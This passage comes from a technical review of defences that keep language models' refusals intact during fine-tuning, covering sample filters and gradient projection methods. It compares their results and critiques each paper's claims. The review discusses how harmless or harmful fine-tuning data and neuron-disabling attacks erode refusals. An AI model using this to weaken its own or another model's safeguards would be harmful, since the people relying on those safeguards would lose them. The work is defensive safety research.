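| Coding | Task: HumanEval | +13.6 | +11.6 | +13.2 |
| Coding | Reference: stereotype score | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Medical questions | Task: MedQA | +3.3 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Medical questions | Reference: TruthfulQA | −6.9 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| Medical questions | Reference: BBQ | −2.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Emotional support | Task: ESConv | +4.7 | +5.3 | +3.9 |
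| Emotional support | Reference: GSM8K | +6.4 | +7.2 | +8.4 |
| Instruction following | Task: IFEval | +3.5 | +2.2 | +4.1 |
| Instruction following | Reference: MMLU | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. The stereotype scores varied between runs by about as much as they differed between methods. The MMLU test had 200 questions, so a difference of half a point is one question.

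The medical experiment shows the clearest trade-off. SAFE-DRIFT lost 3.1 points less on TruthfulQA than random selection, but gained less than half as much on MedQA. For each point gained on MedQA, it lost about 2.5 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 2.1 for random selection and 3.0 for LESS. A developer might therefore get a similar result by training on fewer random samples. Testing this would show whether SAFE-DRIFT does anything more than slow learning.

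Jung and colleagues attribute the large trade-off to overlap between the medical task and the reference behaviour. For the medical task, 77% of the candidates agreed with the target gradient both inside and outside the sensitive directions, compared with 8% for emotional support. A developer can compute this share before training as a rough warning, though it reflects only the signs of the effects, not their sizes.

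They also varied the drift limit. In the medical and emotional-support experiments, a tighter limit tended to lower task accuracy (the rank correlations between the limit and accuracy were 0.75 and 0.67). In the medical experiment, a tighter limit also tended to reduce the damage to reference behaviour, though less consistently (0.48). For emotional support the relationship was reversed (−0.74), because training on the task improved the reference scores and a tighter limit reduced that improvement. One would expect this from a drift measure that doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. Using SAFE-DRIFT to protect refusals might likewise prevent a model with weak safety training from becoming safer.

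The limit does affect measured drift. Across the limits tested, predicted drift had a rank correlation with measured drift of 0.97 in the medical experiment and 0.67 in the emotional-support one. In the coding experiment, SAFE-DRIFT had less drift and a larger task gain than other selection methods that mixed in 10% or 20% of reference examples. When Jung and colleagues repeated the coding experiment on five models, SAFE-DRIFT reduced measured drift by 31% to 60% compared with training on the whole pool. But it used only 15% of the data, and it had the lowest measured drift of the methods on only two of the five models.

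### Selecting samples at right angles to general ability

The orthogonality filter by Zhang, Tian and colleagues also combines task gain with a limit on side effects, but it introduces them at different stages. It scores each sample only by its angle to the general-ability gradient, and it replays general-knowledge samples that conflict with recent task updates. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then selects the cluster of samples for each batch. Its reward increases when task performance improves and decreases when general ability falls, with a heavier penalty if the drop exceeds an allowed amount.

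Zhang and colleagues argue that selecting samples by similarity to the task, as LESS does, or by gradient size, as GrADS does, can let in samples whose gradients conflict with general knowledge. They tested both methods on medical, legal and financial questions. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B.

| Training data | Task tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Random 10% | 51.9% | 69.1% |
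| LESS, 10% | 59.0% | 64.6% |
| GrADS, 10% | 59.6% | 70.5% |
| Orthogonality filter, 10% | 62.1% | 72.1% |

The results support the argument against selecting by similarity better than the argument against selecting by size. LESS lowered the model's general ability by 4.5 points compared with random selection, while GrADS did better than random selection on both measures. The orthogonality filter had the best balance, but Zhang and colleagues overstate its task performance when they call it comparable to or better than training on all the data, since it was 3.9 points lower.

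It is also unclear where the task gain comes from. Without the orthogonality score, the average on the task tests fell to 52.0%, about the same as for random selection, while general ability stayed at 71.8%. Replay therefore seems to provide most of the protection, and the orthogonality score most of the learning. This is odd, because the score contains no information about what a sample teaches. The learned policy does, but replacing it with a fixed mixture lowered the task average only from 60.2% to 58.8%. (The full method scores 60.2% in this set of tests and 62.1% in the main one.)

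The most useful practical finding is that a small model can score the fine-tuning data. When Qwen3-0.6B did the scoring, the 8B model's task average was within 0.3 points of what it reached with scores from its own gradients. Scoring with the smaller model increased compute by 8%, compared with 1,400% for scoring with the 8B model.

These experiments provide no evidence about safety training, because their general tests cover mathematics, knowledge and science questions, not how the models respond to harmful requests. A filter that preserves arithmetic ability might still allow fine-tuning to make a model less likely to refuse such requests.

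### SEAL's learned selector

*SEAL*, presented at ICLR in 2025, addresses safety directly. Instead of scoring samples with a fixed formula, it learns a weight for each sample such that a model trained on the weighted data also does well on safe responses. This is a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\omega} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L\big(\theta^{*}(\omega); z^{\text{safe}}_i\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma_j(\omega)\, L(\theta; z_j).$$

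The inner level trains the model on the $N$ fine-tuning samples with weights $\sigma_j(\omega)$. The outer level adjusts the weights to lower the resulting model's loss on $M$ safe examples. Solving this exactly would mean training a model to completion for every adjustment, so SEAL trains two copies of the model alongside the weights. One copy, $\theta$, learns from the safe examples and the weighted fine-tuning data. The other, $\hat{\theta}$, learns only from the weighted fine-tuning data. The weight of a sample falls if the gap

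$$L(\theta; z_j) - L(\hat{\theta}; z_j)$$

is positive, which means that learning from the safe examples has made the sample harder to fit.

This gap is closely related to gradient conflict. Suppose the first copy differs from the second only by one small step of size $\beta$ on the safe examples, so that $\theta = \hat{\theta} - \beta g_{\text{safe}}$. Then, to first order,

$$L(\theta; z_j) - L(\hat{\theta}; z_j) \approx -\beta \langle g_j, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle.$$

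Conflict filters measure how a step on a fine-tuning sample changes the safety loss, while SEAL measures how steps on safe examples change that sample's loss. For one small step, the two effects are equal. Over many steps, SEAL can also pick up changes that a gradient from the start of training would miss. The first-order result that Zhang and colleagues prove for general ability also comes from a two-level problem.

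In most of its experiments, however, SEAL loses this connection because it leaves out the second copy to save memory. It assumes instead that a large model could fit every sample almost perfectly, so that $L(\hat{\theta}; z_j)$ would be close to zero. The update then depends only on $L(\theta; z_j)$, so the simplified version has the same bias against difficult samples as DualSelect's score but has no separate term for conflict.

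The main test of SEAL used REDORCA, a mixture of ordinary instructions and potentially unsafe dialogues, and SEAL kept 80% of the data. Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on this selection had an average win rate of 64.8% against standard fine-tuning on the two safety tests, compared with 53.5% when data was removed at random. On ordinary instructions, the win rates were 53.9% and 50.8%. Adding a few safety examples to the selected data raised the safety average to 72.2% and left the win rate on ordinary instructions at 53.9%. Chen and colleagues later found SEAL weaker than newer filters on the same mixture.

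The filter improved both safety and task scores, but the data in this experiment involved little trade-off between them. The "safe" examples were 112,000 ordinary instructions from SlimOrca, the collection that also supplied the harmless part of the training data and the task test. A selector trained to favour SlimOrca over unsafe dialogues should therefore improve both scores.

The developers also varied the amount of data they kept for Merlinite-7B, a model derived from Mistral-7B, and trained the selector on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini or Pythia-2.8B. The table gives the changes in win rate relative to standard fine-tuning, in percentage points.

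| Data kept | Safety | Task |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL, 80% (Phi-3) | +19.1 | +5.8 |
| SEAL, 80% (Pythia) | +15.7 | +4.8 |
| Random 80% | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| SEAL, 20% (Phi-3) | +14.2 | +3.3 |
| SEAL, 20% (Pythia) | +14.5 | +4.7 |
| Random 20% | +15.2 | +2.9 |

When 80% of the data was kept, SEAL produced a much safer model than random removal did. When only 20% was kept, SEAL's model was no safer and only slightly better at the task. Evidently, when a developer discards most of the data, training on less can protect safety as well as careful selection does. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours on one GPU, about as long as the 16 hours of fine-tuning on all the data.

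SEAL made little difference when the fine-tuning data was harmless. On OpenOrca, with 90% of the samples kept, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average safety win rate of 52.3, compared with 51.8 for random removal. Its task win rate was 49.8, a loss of 0.2 points from standard fine-tuning, while random removal lost 1.2. The developers attributed the small loss to having less data. The safe set was again questionable because it came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and Qi and colleagues had found that training on Alpaca weakens refusals. The experiment doesn't show how well SEAL would work on harmless data if its safe examples were proper refusals.

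### Screening part of a medical dataset

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) adapts SEAL to medical advice and then adds unscreened data back in. Its method, S-BDS, penalizes uneven weights because SEAL concentrates weight on a few samples. On REDORCA with Llama-3.1, SEAL gave the top 5% of samples 42% of the total weight, and S-BDS reduced this to 13%. Under SEAL, most of the other samples had weights close to zero, which makes their order unreliable. This matters for a filter that keeps 80% of samples, because it depends on the order near the bottom.

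The data came from 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. GPT-5.6 Sol judged only 28% of the answers to be relatively safe and rewrote 45,000 answers. Clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewritten answers, which became the safe set. The selection pool held the other 20,000 rewritten answers and 5,000 original answers with high risk scores.

S-BDS kept 80% of this pool, the same share that a perfect selector would keep. The medical score below comes from HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers for accuracy, completeness and communication. A model judged the safety of answers to risky patient questions, and the safe rate is the share of answers it judged safe. This rate therefore measures the safety of medical advice more than refusal of malicious requests.

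| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, medical | Llama-3.1-8B, safe | Qwen3-8B, medical | Qwen3-8B, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 15.1% | 57.3% | 30.8% | 79.8% |
| Random 80% | 14.6% | 62.9% | 31.2% | 81.8% |
| SEAL, 80% | 18.9% | 64.7% | 31.3% | 82.6% |
| S-BDS, 80% | 19.0% | 69.3% | 31.8% | 85.6% |

Random removal produced nearly half of the safety improvement for Llama and a third for Qwen. S-BDS improved safety more than random removal did without lowering the medical score, as one would hope when the samples to remove are bad answers rather than useful ones that conflict with safety.

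For the final model, the developers combined the selected answers with the clinician-reviewed ones and added 50,000 unscreened exchanges to preserve coverage of medical topics. They varied how often training drew on the screened data and kept the number of training steps fixed.

| Share from screened data | Llama-3.1-8B, medical | Llama-3.1-8B, safe | Qwen3-8B, medical | Qwen3-8B, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
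| 0% | 19.9% | 38.0% | 33.5% | 69.7% |
| 25% | 20.5% | 42.7% | 33.9% | 71.9% |
| 50% | 21.3% | 55.6% | 34.2% | 78.5% |
| 75% | 20.1% | 64.2% | 33.2% | 82.6% |
| 100% | 19.8% | 74.7% | 33.0% | 86.3% |

The medical score was highest with an equal mixture, but coverage seems to have mattered little. Compared with using only screened data, the equal mixture raised the medical score by 1.5 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen, but lowered the safe rate by 19.1 and 7.7 points respectively. That looks like a poor trade for patient-facing advice, and the medical gain could be noise because each setting had only one training run.

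The mixture also can't show how much selection contributed, because more than half of the screened part consists of clinician-reviewed answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten to avoid the five kinds of risk the safety test covers. Repeating the mixture with 20,000 random answers from the pool in place of the selected ones would separate the benefit of selection from that of rewriting.

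## Correcting the update instead of dropping the sample

Dropping a sample also loses what the model would have learned from it. Developers can instead keep all the data and change the training step. At each step, they compute the batch's gradient and a safety gradient. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the batch gradient that opposes the safety gradient.

### Projecting the gradient

Let $g$ be the average gradient of a batch and $s$ the safety gradient. If $g \cdot s$ is negative, the corrected gradient is

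$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s.$$

Otherwise $g$ stays as it is. The subtracted term is the component of $g$ along $s$, so $g'$ is perpendicular to $s$. A small step along $g'$ therefore leaves the safety loss roughly unchanged.

In the earlier example with five samples, the average gradient is $(-0.08, 0.82)$ and the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$. The correction changes the average gradient to $(0, 0.82)$, so the safety loss stays level instead of rising, and total task progress stays at 4.1. Dropping sample D made the safety loss fall but reduced task progress by 0.4.

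The example favors the correction because it treats learning the task and protecting safety as perpendicular. In general, the projection reduces first-order progress on the batch by a fraction equal to the squared cosine between $g$ and $s$. A cosine of −0.1 reduces progress by 1%, and −0.5 reduces it by 25%.

Correcting each sample's gradient before averaging would do better still. The average would become $(0.14, 0.82)$, which is better than dropping D on both safety and task progress, because the conflict from C and D would no longer offset the support from A and E. But this requires a separate gradient for every sample, and the three methods below all correct the gradient of a whole batch.

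### SafeGrad

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this projection in *SafeGrad* to customer data that may contain harmful examples. They measure the cosine between the batch and safety gradients as the harmful share of the data grows.

| Harmful share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Even on entirely harmful data, the projection would reduce first-order progress by less than 3%. Harmless data showed no conflict on average, so the projection would remove little, though single batches could still conflict. But Zhang, Ma and colleagues found mostly negative cosines for harmless mathematics and database queries, so the amount of conflict may depend on the model or the safety examples.

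SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient to the update:

$$g_{\text{final}} = g' + \rho\, s,$$

with $\rho = 1$ by default. Here $s$ is the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and current models' outputs on harmful prompts, the loss that needed only ten safety examples where the usual one needed 100. This term pulls the model's responses back towards the original ones. It is zero at the start of training, so SafeGrad can only begin to correct once the model has drifted. It also gives the model no reason to become safer than it was.

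In the main experiment, Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on 1,000 samples that mixed sentiment classification with harmful questions and their answers. SafeGrad used 100 safety examples, and SafeInstr mixed 100 into the training data. The team measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Harmful share | ASR, standard | ASR, SafeInstr | ASR, SafeGrad | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, SafeGrad |
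|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 94.38% | 93.69% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% | 94.15% | 93.58% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% | 94.50% | 93.92% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% | 94.38% | 93.46% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% | 94.04% | 93.92% |

SafeGrad's ASR hardly changed as the share of harmful data grew, while SafeInstr's rose steeply. SafeGrad reduced accuracy by less than one point, or at most eight of the 872 test cases. When the task was school mathematics instead of sentiment classification, SafeGrad lowered the average ASR from 33.2% to 3.8% and raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.2%. Staying close to the original model may have preserved some mathematical ability that standard fine-tuning damaged.

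It is unclear how much of the protection comes from the projection. Yi and colleagues varied $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 but did not try zero or test the added safety gradient without the projection. In the closest comparison, with 20% harmful data, SafeGrad with the usual loss on refusals had an ASR of 11.7%, against 32.7% for SafeInstr. But SafeGrad's extra training on refusals could explain much of the difference, because it adds a full safety gradient at every step, whereas refusals make up only about a tenth of SafeInstr's data. The table also starts at 5% harmful data, so it doesn't show whether SafeGrad prevents the damage from harmless samples.

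### SPF and the low-rank safety subspace

Zhang and colleagues presented SPF (safety-preserving fine-tuning) in January 2026. SPF does not add a safety gradient to the update, so any protection must come from the projection, which removes several directions from the update at once.

The gradient of a parameter matrix is itself a matrix, and singular value decomposition splits it into simple pieces. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ten largest pieces accounted for 85% of the squared size of the safety gradient, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for database queries. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety occupies a low-rank subspace, meaning a small number of directions. But part of the difference could come from the text. Each token contributes one simple piece to the gradient, so short, similar refusals would produce few distinct pieces even if safety depended on many directions.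 A comparison with equally short and repetitive task responses would help rule this out.

SPF estimates the subspace from one example, a request to bypass safety checks paired with a brief refusal. The main directions from a single example overlapped with those from a full batch by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, an example about a specific category of harm protected mainly against that category, while a general one worked about as well as the average of 64 varied examples.

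If the batch gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, SPF takes the leading $k$ directions of the safety gradient for each parameter matrix, puts them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and replaces the task gradient $G$ with

$$G' = G - UU^{\top}G.$$

This can remove much more than the simple projection. Suppose the safety gradient is a 2 by 2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the task gradient is

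$$G = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inner product is −2. The simple projection would change the −2 to zero and leave the rest alone. SPF sets the whole top row to zero, including the 3, which had no first-order effect on safety. This gives up some learning but leaves a margin for error if the safety gradient is slightly wrong. With $k$ around 10 and matrices with thousands of rows, the amount of learning lost should usually be small. Zhang and colleagues found that values of 10 to 20 worked best, and that 100 or more noticeably lowered math accuracy.

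### What SPF's guarantees assume

Zhang and colleagues prove that the projection slows learning of the task by a factor of only $r/(r-k)$, where $r$ is the number of rows in each matrix. With 4,096 rows and $k = 10$, that is about 0.2%. The proof assumes that the safety subspace is random and independent of the task gradient, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that the two often conflict. If the subspace and the gradient overlap more than random directions would, the projection removes more of the task gradient than the theorem accounts for.

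They also bound how far the safety loss can rise over $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_{\text{safety}}] \le K_s\, \eta\, \big(L_{\text{task}}(\theta_0) - L_{\text{task}}(\theta_T)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} K_s K_u\, \eta^3\, T \sigma^2.$$

The constants $K_s$ and $K_u$ are upper bounds on the curvature of the safety and task losses, and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the batch gradients. The first term means that safety may drift more as the model learns more, though a small learning rate limits this drift.

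This bound assumes that every step is exactly perpendicular to the true safety gradient, but SPF estimates that gradient from one example and removes only its leading directions. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which rescales updates and can bring back some of the conflict after the projection. The proof appears to drop a noise term of order $K_s \eta^2 T \sigma^2$, which would be at least as large as the noise term in the formula. The theorems make it plausible that the correction works, but they don't guarantee it for the models in the experiments.

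### SPF's results

The table compares SPF with standard fine-tuning after five passes. The task score is accuracy for mathematics and word overlap with the correct answer for database queries.

| Model and task | ASR before | ASR, standard | ASR, SPF | Task before | Task, standard | Task, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
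| Llama-3.1-8B, queries | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 26.4% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 28.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B, queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 12.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 70.6% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, queries | 12.1% | 21.8% | 1.5% | 78.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

(For Qwen2.5 after standard training on queries, two other tables in the paper give 27.0% instead of 21.8%.)

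These task results are more informative than most in this field because they include scores from before fine-tuning. SPF kept at least 97% of the improvement in every row. In a test on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, it took 28% more GPU time than standard fine-tuning.

The safety results are harder to believe. Mistral's ASR fell from 23.6% to 1.8% after training on mathematics, although SPF never updated the model on a refusal. Zhang and colleagues explain that SPF does not change batches that support safety. If some batches push towards safety and others away from it, correcting only the harmful ones leaves a net push towards safety, much as one-sided filtering does. It would still be surprising if mathematics problems alone taught Mistral to refuse nearly every harmful request. Zhang and colleagues do not report over-refusal, so the model may also have begun to refuse more harmless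 requests.

### Choosing at random which gradient to correct

SafeGrad and SPF always correct the task gradient, which gives safety priority. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses at random which of the two conflicting gradients to correct, so neither objective always has priority. The method, presented in August 2026, is designed to make refusals survive attacks that switch off the neurons most important for safety. During training, it switches off those neurons and teaches the model to refuse without them, so its safety gradient reflects new learning as well as the protection of existing refusals.

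When the task and safety gradients conflict at a step, NeuronGuard projects one, leaves the other unchanged and adds the two. In the five-sample example, projecting the task gradient gives a total of $(1, 0.82)$. Projecting the safety gradient instead gives about $(0.91, 0.92)$, which is slightly worse for safety and better for the task.

Correcting the safety gradient does not stop the task gradient from opposing safety, although Gao and colleagues claim that it ensures the two objectives never progress in opposing directions. If the task gradient were $(-2, 4)$, the corrected safety gradient would be $(0.8, 0.4)$ and the total $(-1.2, 4.4)$. The safety loss would rise more than if NeuronGuard had added the two original gradients. A developer who mainly wants to protect refusals would do better to correct the task gradient every time.

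The experiments don't test that option. Gao and colleagues compare the random choice with two alternatives, no correction and correcting both gradients at once, using Llama-3.1-8B on sentiment classification. The attack success rate (ASR) is for an attack that switches off safety neurons.

| Version | Task accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 92% | 4% |
| No correction | 59% | 80% |
| Both corrected | 66% | 22% |

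An accuracy of 59% is little better than chance on a two-class task. Such a large drop from leaving out the correction is odd, since SafeInstr also trains on task and safety examples together and kept about 94% accuracy on the same task in the SafeGrad experiments. Correcting both gradients should also help both objectives to first order. The poor results may be due more to NeuronGuard's demanding safety loss than to gradient conflict in general.

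The full method kept the attack success rate at or below 4% for all three models and six attacks. Task accuracy was 1 to 7 points lower than with undefended fine-tuning. The largest drop was on school mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy fell from 65% to 58%.

### Whether to correct or to filter

Correcting the update has an advantage over filtering when most examples of a useful skill conflict with safety, because the model still learns from the part of each gradient that does not oppose safety. Correction can also handle damage spread thinly over thousands of samples, which a filter would miss. The small conflicts add up in the batch gradient, and a projection can remove them together. Correction also uses the current safety gradient at each step, so it doesn't depend on scores from the start of training.

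Removing openly harmful samples is better than keeping them and correcting their updates. A projection may stop a sample with instructions for making a weapon from weakening refusals, but the model can still learn the instructions. Someone who later gets past the refusals could then obtain more dangerous answers.

Correction also requires control over training, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of NeuronGuard. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's interface usually can't change the update but can upload filtered data. A developer can filter a dataset once and share it, as Reddy and colleagues did with SafeTulu, and others can inspect what the filter removed. Correction adds computation to every training run. Yi and colleagues multiply GPU memory by time to measure this, and find that SafeGrad uses 3.8 times as much as standard fine-tuning, or twice as much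 with the simpler loss on refusals.

None of these experiments compares a projection with a data filter under equal conditions. The SafeGrad, SPF and NeuronGuard papers have no data filters among their baselines. The ablations by Chen and colleagues come closest, since they used the same model, data and judge. DualSelect did slightly worse on both safety and the task with only its correction than with only its filter. The two versions took almost the same time, 1.21 and 1.24 times that of standard fine-tuning. But DualSelect's correction adds a safety gradient and does not use projection. The adapted version of SPF in the same paper seems to have used task samples that DualSelect had already selected.

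A fair test would train copies of one model on the same data, one with a projection, one with a filter and one with random removal. The projection and the filter would use the same safety examples. Harmless data would be the most useful for this test, because GradShield and SafeGrad both bring the ASR close to zero on openly harmful mixtures, which leaves little difference to measure.

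## Does removing conflict protect safety?

Filtering out the most conflicting samples can protect a model only if the remaining samples do much less damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models only on the least conflicting samples. The models still answered more than half of the harmful requests in the test.

### Training on the least conflicting samples

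The experiment used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Meta's released model answered 6.2% of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Guo and colleagues trained the other two further on refusals, using 256 examples for Align-256 and about 10,000 for Align-10k, until neither answered any of these requests. They then picked sets of 100 Alpaca samples, either at random or from one end of a conflict ranking, and trained all of a model's parameters on each set for five passes in batches of 20, a total of only 25 updates.

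They ranked the samples in two ways. The first uses the cosine between a sample's gradient and the gradient of openly harmful answers from the attack by Qi and colleagues. Because those answers are unsafe, the samples with the lowest cosine conflict least with safety. The second ranking comes from *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which looks for outliers among harmless samples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after training.

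| Model | 100 random samples | 100 least conflicting, by cosine | 100 least conflicting, by outlier ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.20% | 52.70% | 66.67% |
| Align-256 | 83.00% | 54.20% | 61.82% |
| Align-10k | 63.40% | 54.55% | 70.61% |

The paper gives no figures for the most conflicting samples, but it states that they damaged safety about as much as the other sets did.

Choosing by cosine lowered the ASR by about a third for the first two models and a seventh for Align-10k. The outlier ranking helped less and made Align-10k 7 points worse than random samples did. Some of that may be noise, since another table in the paper gives ASRs that differ by 1 to 4 points for what seems to be the same training on random samples.

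Guo and colleagues claim in their introduction that the result rules out conflict as the primary cause. In their results section, they make the weaker claim that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. Even that claim depends on the ranking, because the least conflicting samples in Alpaca may still conflict with safety, and the paper doesn't report cosines for these samples. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found mostly negative cosines between safety and ordinary tasks, so a set with no conflict may be hard to find.

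The cosine ranking also lacks a safe anchor, which He and colleagues needed to rank Alpaca samples correctly. When they used both anchors, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 lowest-ranked samples gave an ASR of only 3.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on SQSD's lowest-risk group of 1,000 gave 0.36%. The training settings differed, but these results make it doubtful that every subset of Alpaca destroys safety. Repeating the new experiment with the two-anchor score or SQSD would be easy.

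### General drift as a rival explanation

Guo and colleagues attribute the damage to general drift. They argue that almost any fine-tuning moves the parameters, and that refusals break first because they depend on a few sensitive directions near the model's output. They call this dependence "routing". The model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that signal into a refusal.

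Their main evidence is curvature, a measure of how sensitive the loss on refusals is to a small step in the worst direction. In one matrix of the final layer, training on 100 harmless samples raised this curvature 11.2-fold, while the same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

This may be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues estimate curvature from the gradients on refusals, which tend to grow when a model gets worse at predicting refusals, for whatever reason. The curvature before the harmless training also doesn't match the outcome. The extra safety training had made it roughly a hundred times lower across most of the network, which should have made refusals sturdier, but Align-256 became less safe than the released model.

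They also copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the model computes its next word almost directly from these activations, so copying them would restore most of the preference no matter which layers were damaged.

The recovery experiments are more convincing. After training on 100 harmless samples, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting each response with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR of Align-10k from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. The model evidently still had much of what refusal requires. This fits the routing account, but conflicting samples could have disrupted the routing as easily as general drift could.

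If drift were random, noise should have the same effect as fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's parameters. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's safety had disappeared, while its general usefulness was declining only slowly. They also found that fine-tuned models further from their starting point tended to have higher attack success rates. Both results support the idea that refusals are fragile.

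The amount of noise matters, however. Spread over the 6.7 billion or so parameters of a 7B model, it would have a total length of about

$$0.004 \times \sqrt{6.7 \times 10^9} \approx 330.$$

Kim and colleagues plot distances of only up to about 6 for fine-tuned models. If both figures cover all the parameters, a random movement has to be about 50 times longer than the movement from fine-tuning to do comparable damage, so the direction of fine-tuning must matter a great deal.

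Springer and colleagues also argue against random drift, which would cause a gradual decline. They cite experiments in which refusals fell sharply within five updates on harmless data. They also cite work in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect.

A better version of the drift account is that most instruction data pushes the model in roughly the same direction, such as towards answering immediately. Drift would then be a conflict that nearly every sample shares, so filtering would do little about it because the remaining samples would push the same way. Correcting the update would work better in this case.

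Some data seems to lack the shared push, though. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 samples from ORCA, another instruction set, the ASR was 0.0%, compared with 15.96% after training on Dolly, which is about the same size. If they used the same settings for both, the amount of training can't explain the difference, so the choice of data must matter.

### From 100 samples to a large LoRA run

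Most developers who fine-tune on a budget use LoRA and thousands of samples. Guo and colleagues trained with LoRA and on larger random sets, but they did not try either approach with low-conflict data. The table shows their results for the released Llama model, with three tests of general ability: MMLU (knowledge), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and ARC-Easy (school science).

| Training on Alpaca | ASR | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
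|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| 100 samples, all parameters | 75.4% | 55.0% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| 100 samples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 83.7% |
| 5,000 samples, all parameters | 71.2% | 28.0% | 72.6% | 55.4% |
| 5,000 samples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 86.2% | 76.1% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 random samples did not damage this model's safety, so a filter had nothing to prevent. The two models with extra safety training did worse, at 24.5% for Align-256 and 11.0% for Align-10k, but these rates are far below those from training all parameters.

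Training all the parameters lowered the model's MMLU score by 13.6 points after just 100 samples, and after 5,000 the score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of ability as comparatively limited, and it was smaller than the loss of safety. But few developers would keep a model that had lost so much knowledge, and a filter's failure under these conditions is weak evidence about how it would perform in a gentler run.

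Guo and colleagues used 100 samples, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.00005. These settings were also close to the worst ones that Guan and colleagues found. In their experiments on Dolly, harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 selected samples and fell as they added more. It also peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, and levelled off at learning rates above 0.00005.

The 44.8% ASR reached after 5,000 samples of LoRA training still needs an explanation. For the released Qwen2.5-7B, ASR rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%. Training with LoRA on a low-conflict set of 5,000 samples would show much better how filters perform in practice. The original experiment also doesn't show how filtering affects task performance. It reports no ability scores for the low-conflict sets, and none of its tests measures how well the models follow instructions, which is what Alpaca teaches.

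### Selecting samples by gradient size

If conflict isn't the main cause, a filter that ignores it might work just as well. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, from April 2026, describes one that needs no safety reference set. It selects from each batch in three stages:

1. It computes each sample's loss and drops samples more than one standard deviation from the batch average, which leaves about 68%.
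2. It computes the length of the gradient for each remaining sample.
3. It keeps the samples whose lengths are closest to the median, normally enough to make up 20% of the batch.

Suppose seven samples in a batch of ten pass the first stage, with gradient lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 and 20. The median is 4, so the filter would select the samples with lengths of 4 and 3 for training.

The simplest test compared sets of 3,000 Dolly samples, so every model had the same amount of training. Qwen2.5-7B began with an attack success rate of 2.1%. Training on the samples with the largest gradients raised it to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for random samples and 5.8% for samples with mid-sized gradients. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates after training were 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%, in the same order.

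In the main experiments, the developers used LoRA to train each model on four datasets in turn: Dolly, school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD). The table shows ASRs averaged over the training stages. The task score is the average accuracy on the last three datasets, measured after each of the last three stages.

| Model | Measure | All data | Random selection | Middling gradients | Smallest gradients |
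|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASR | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
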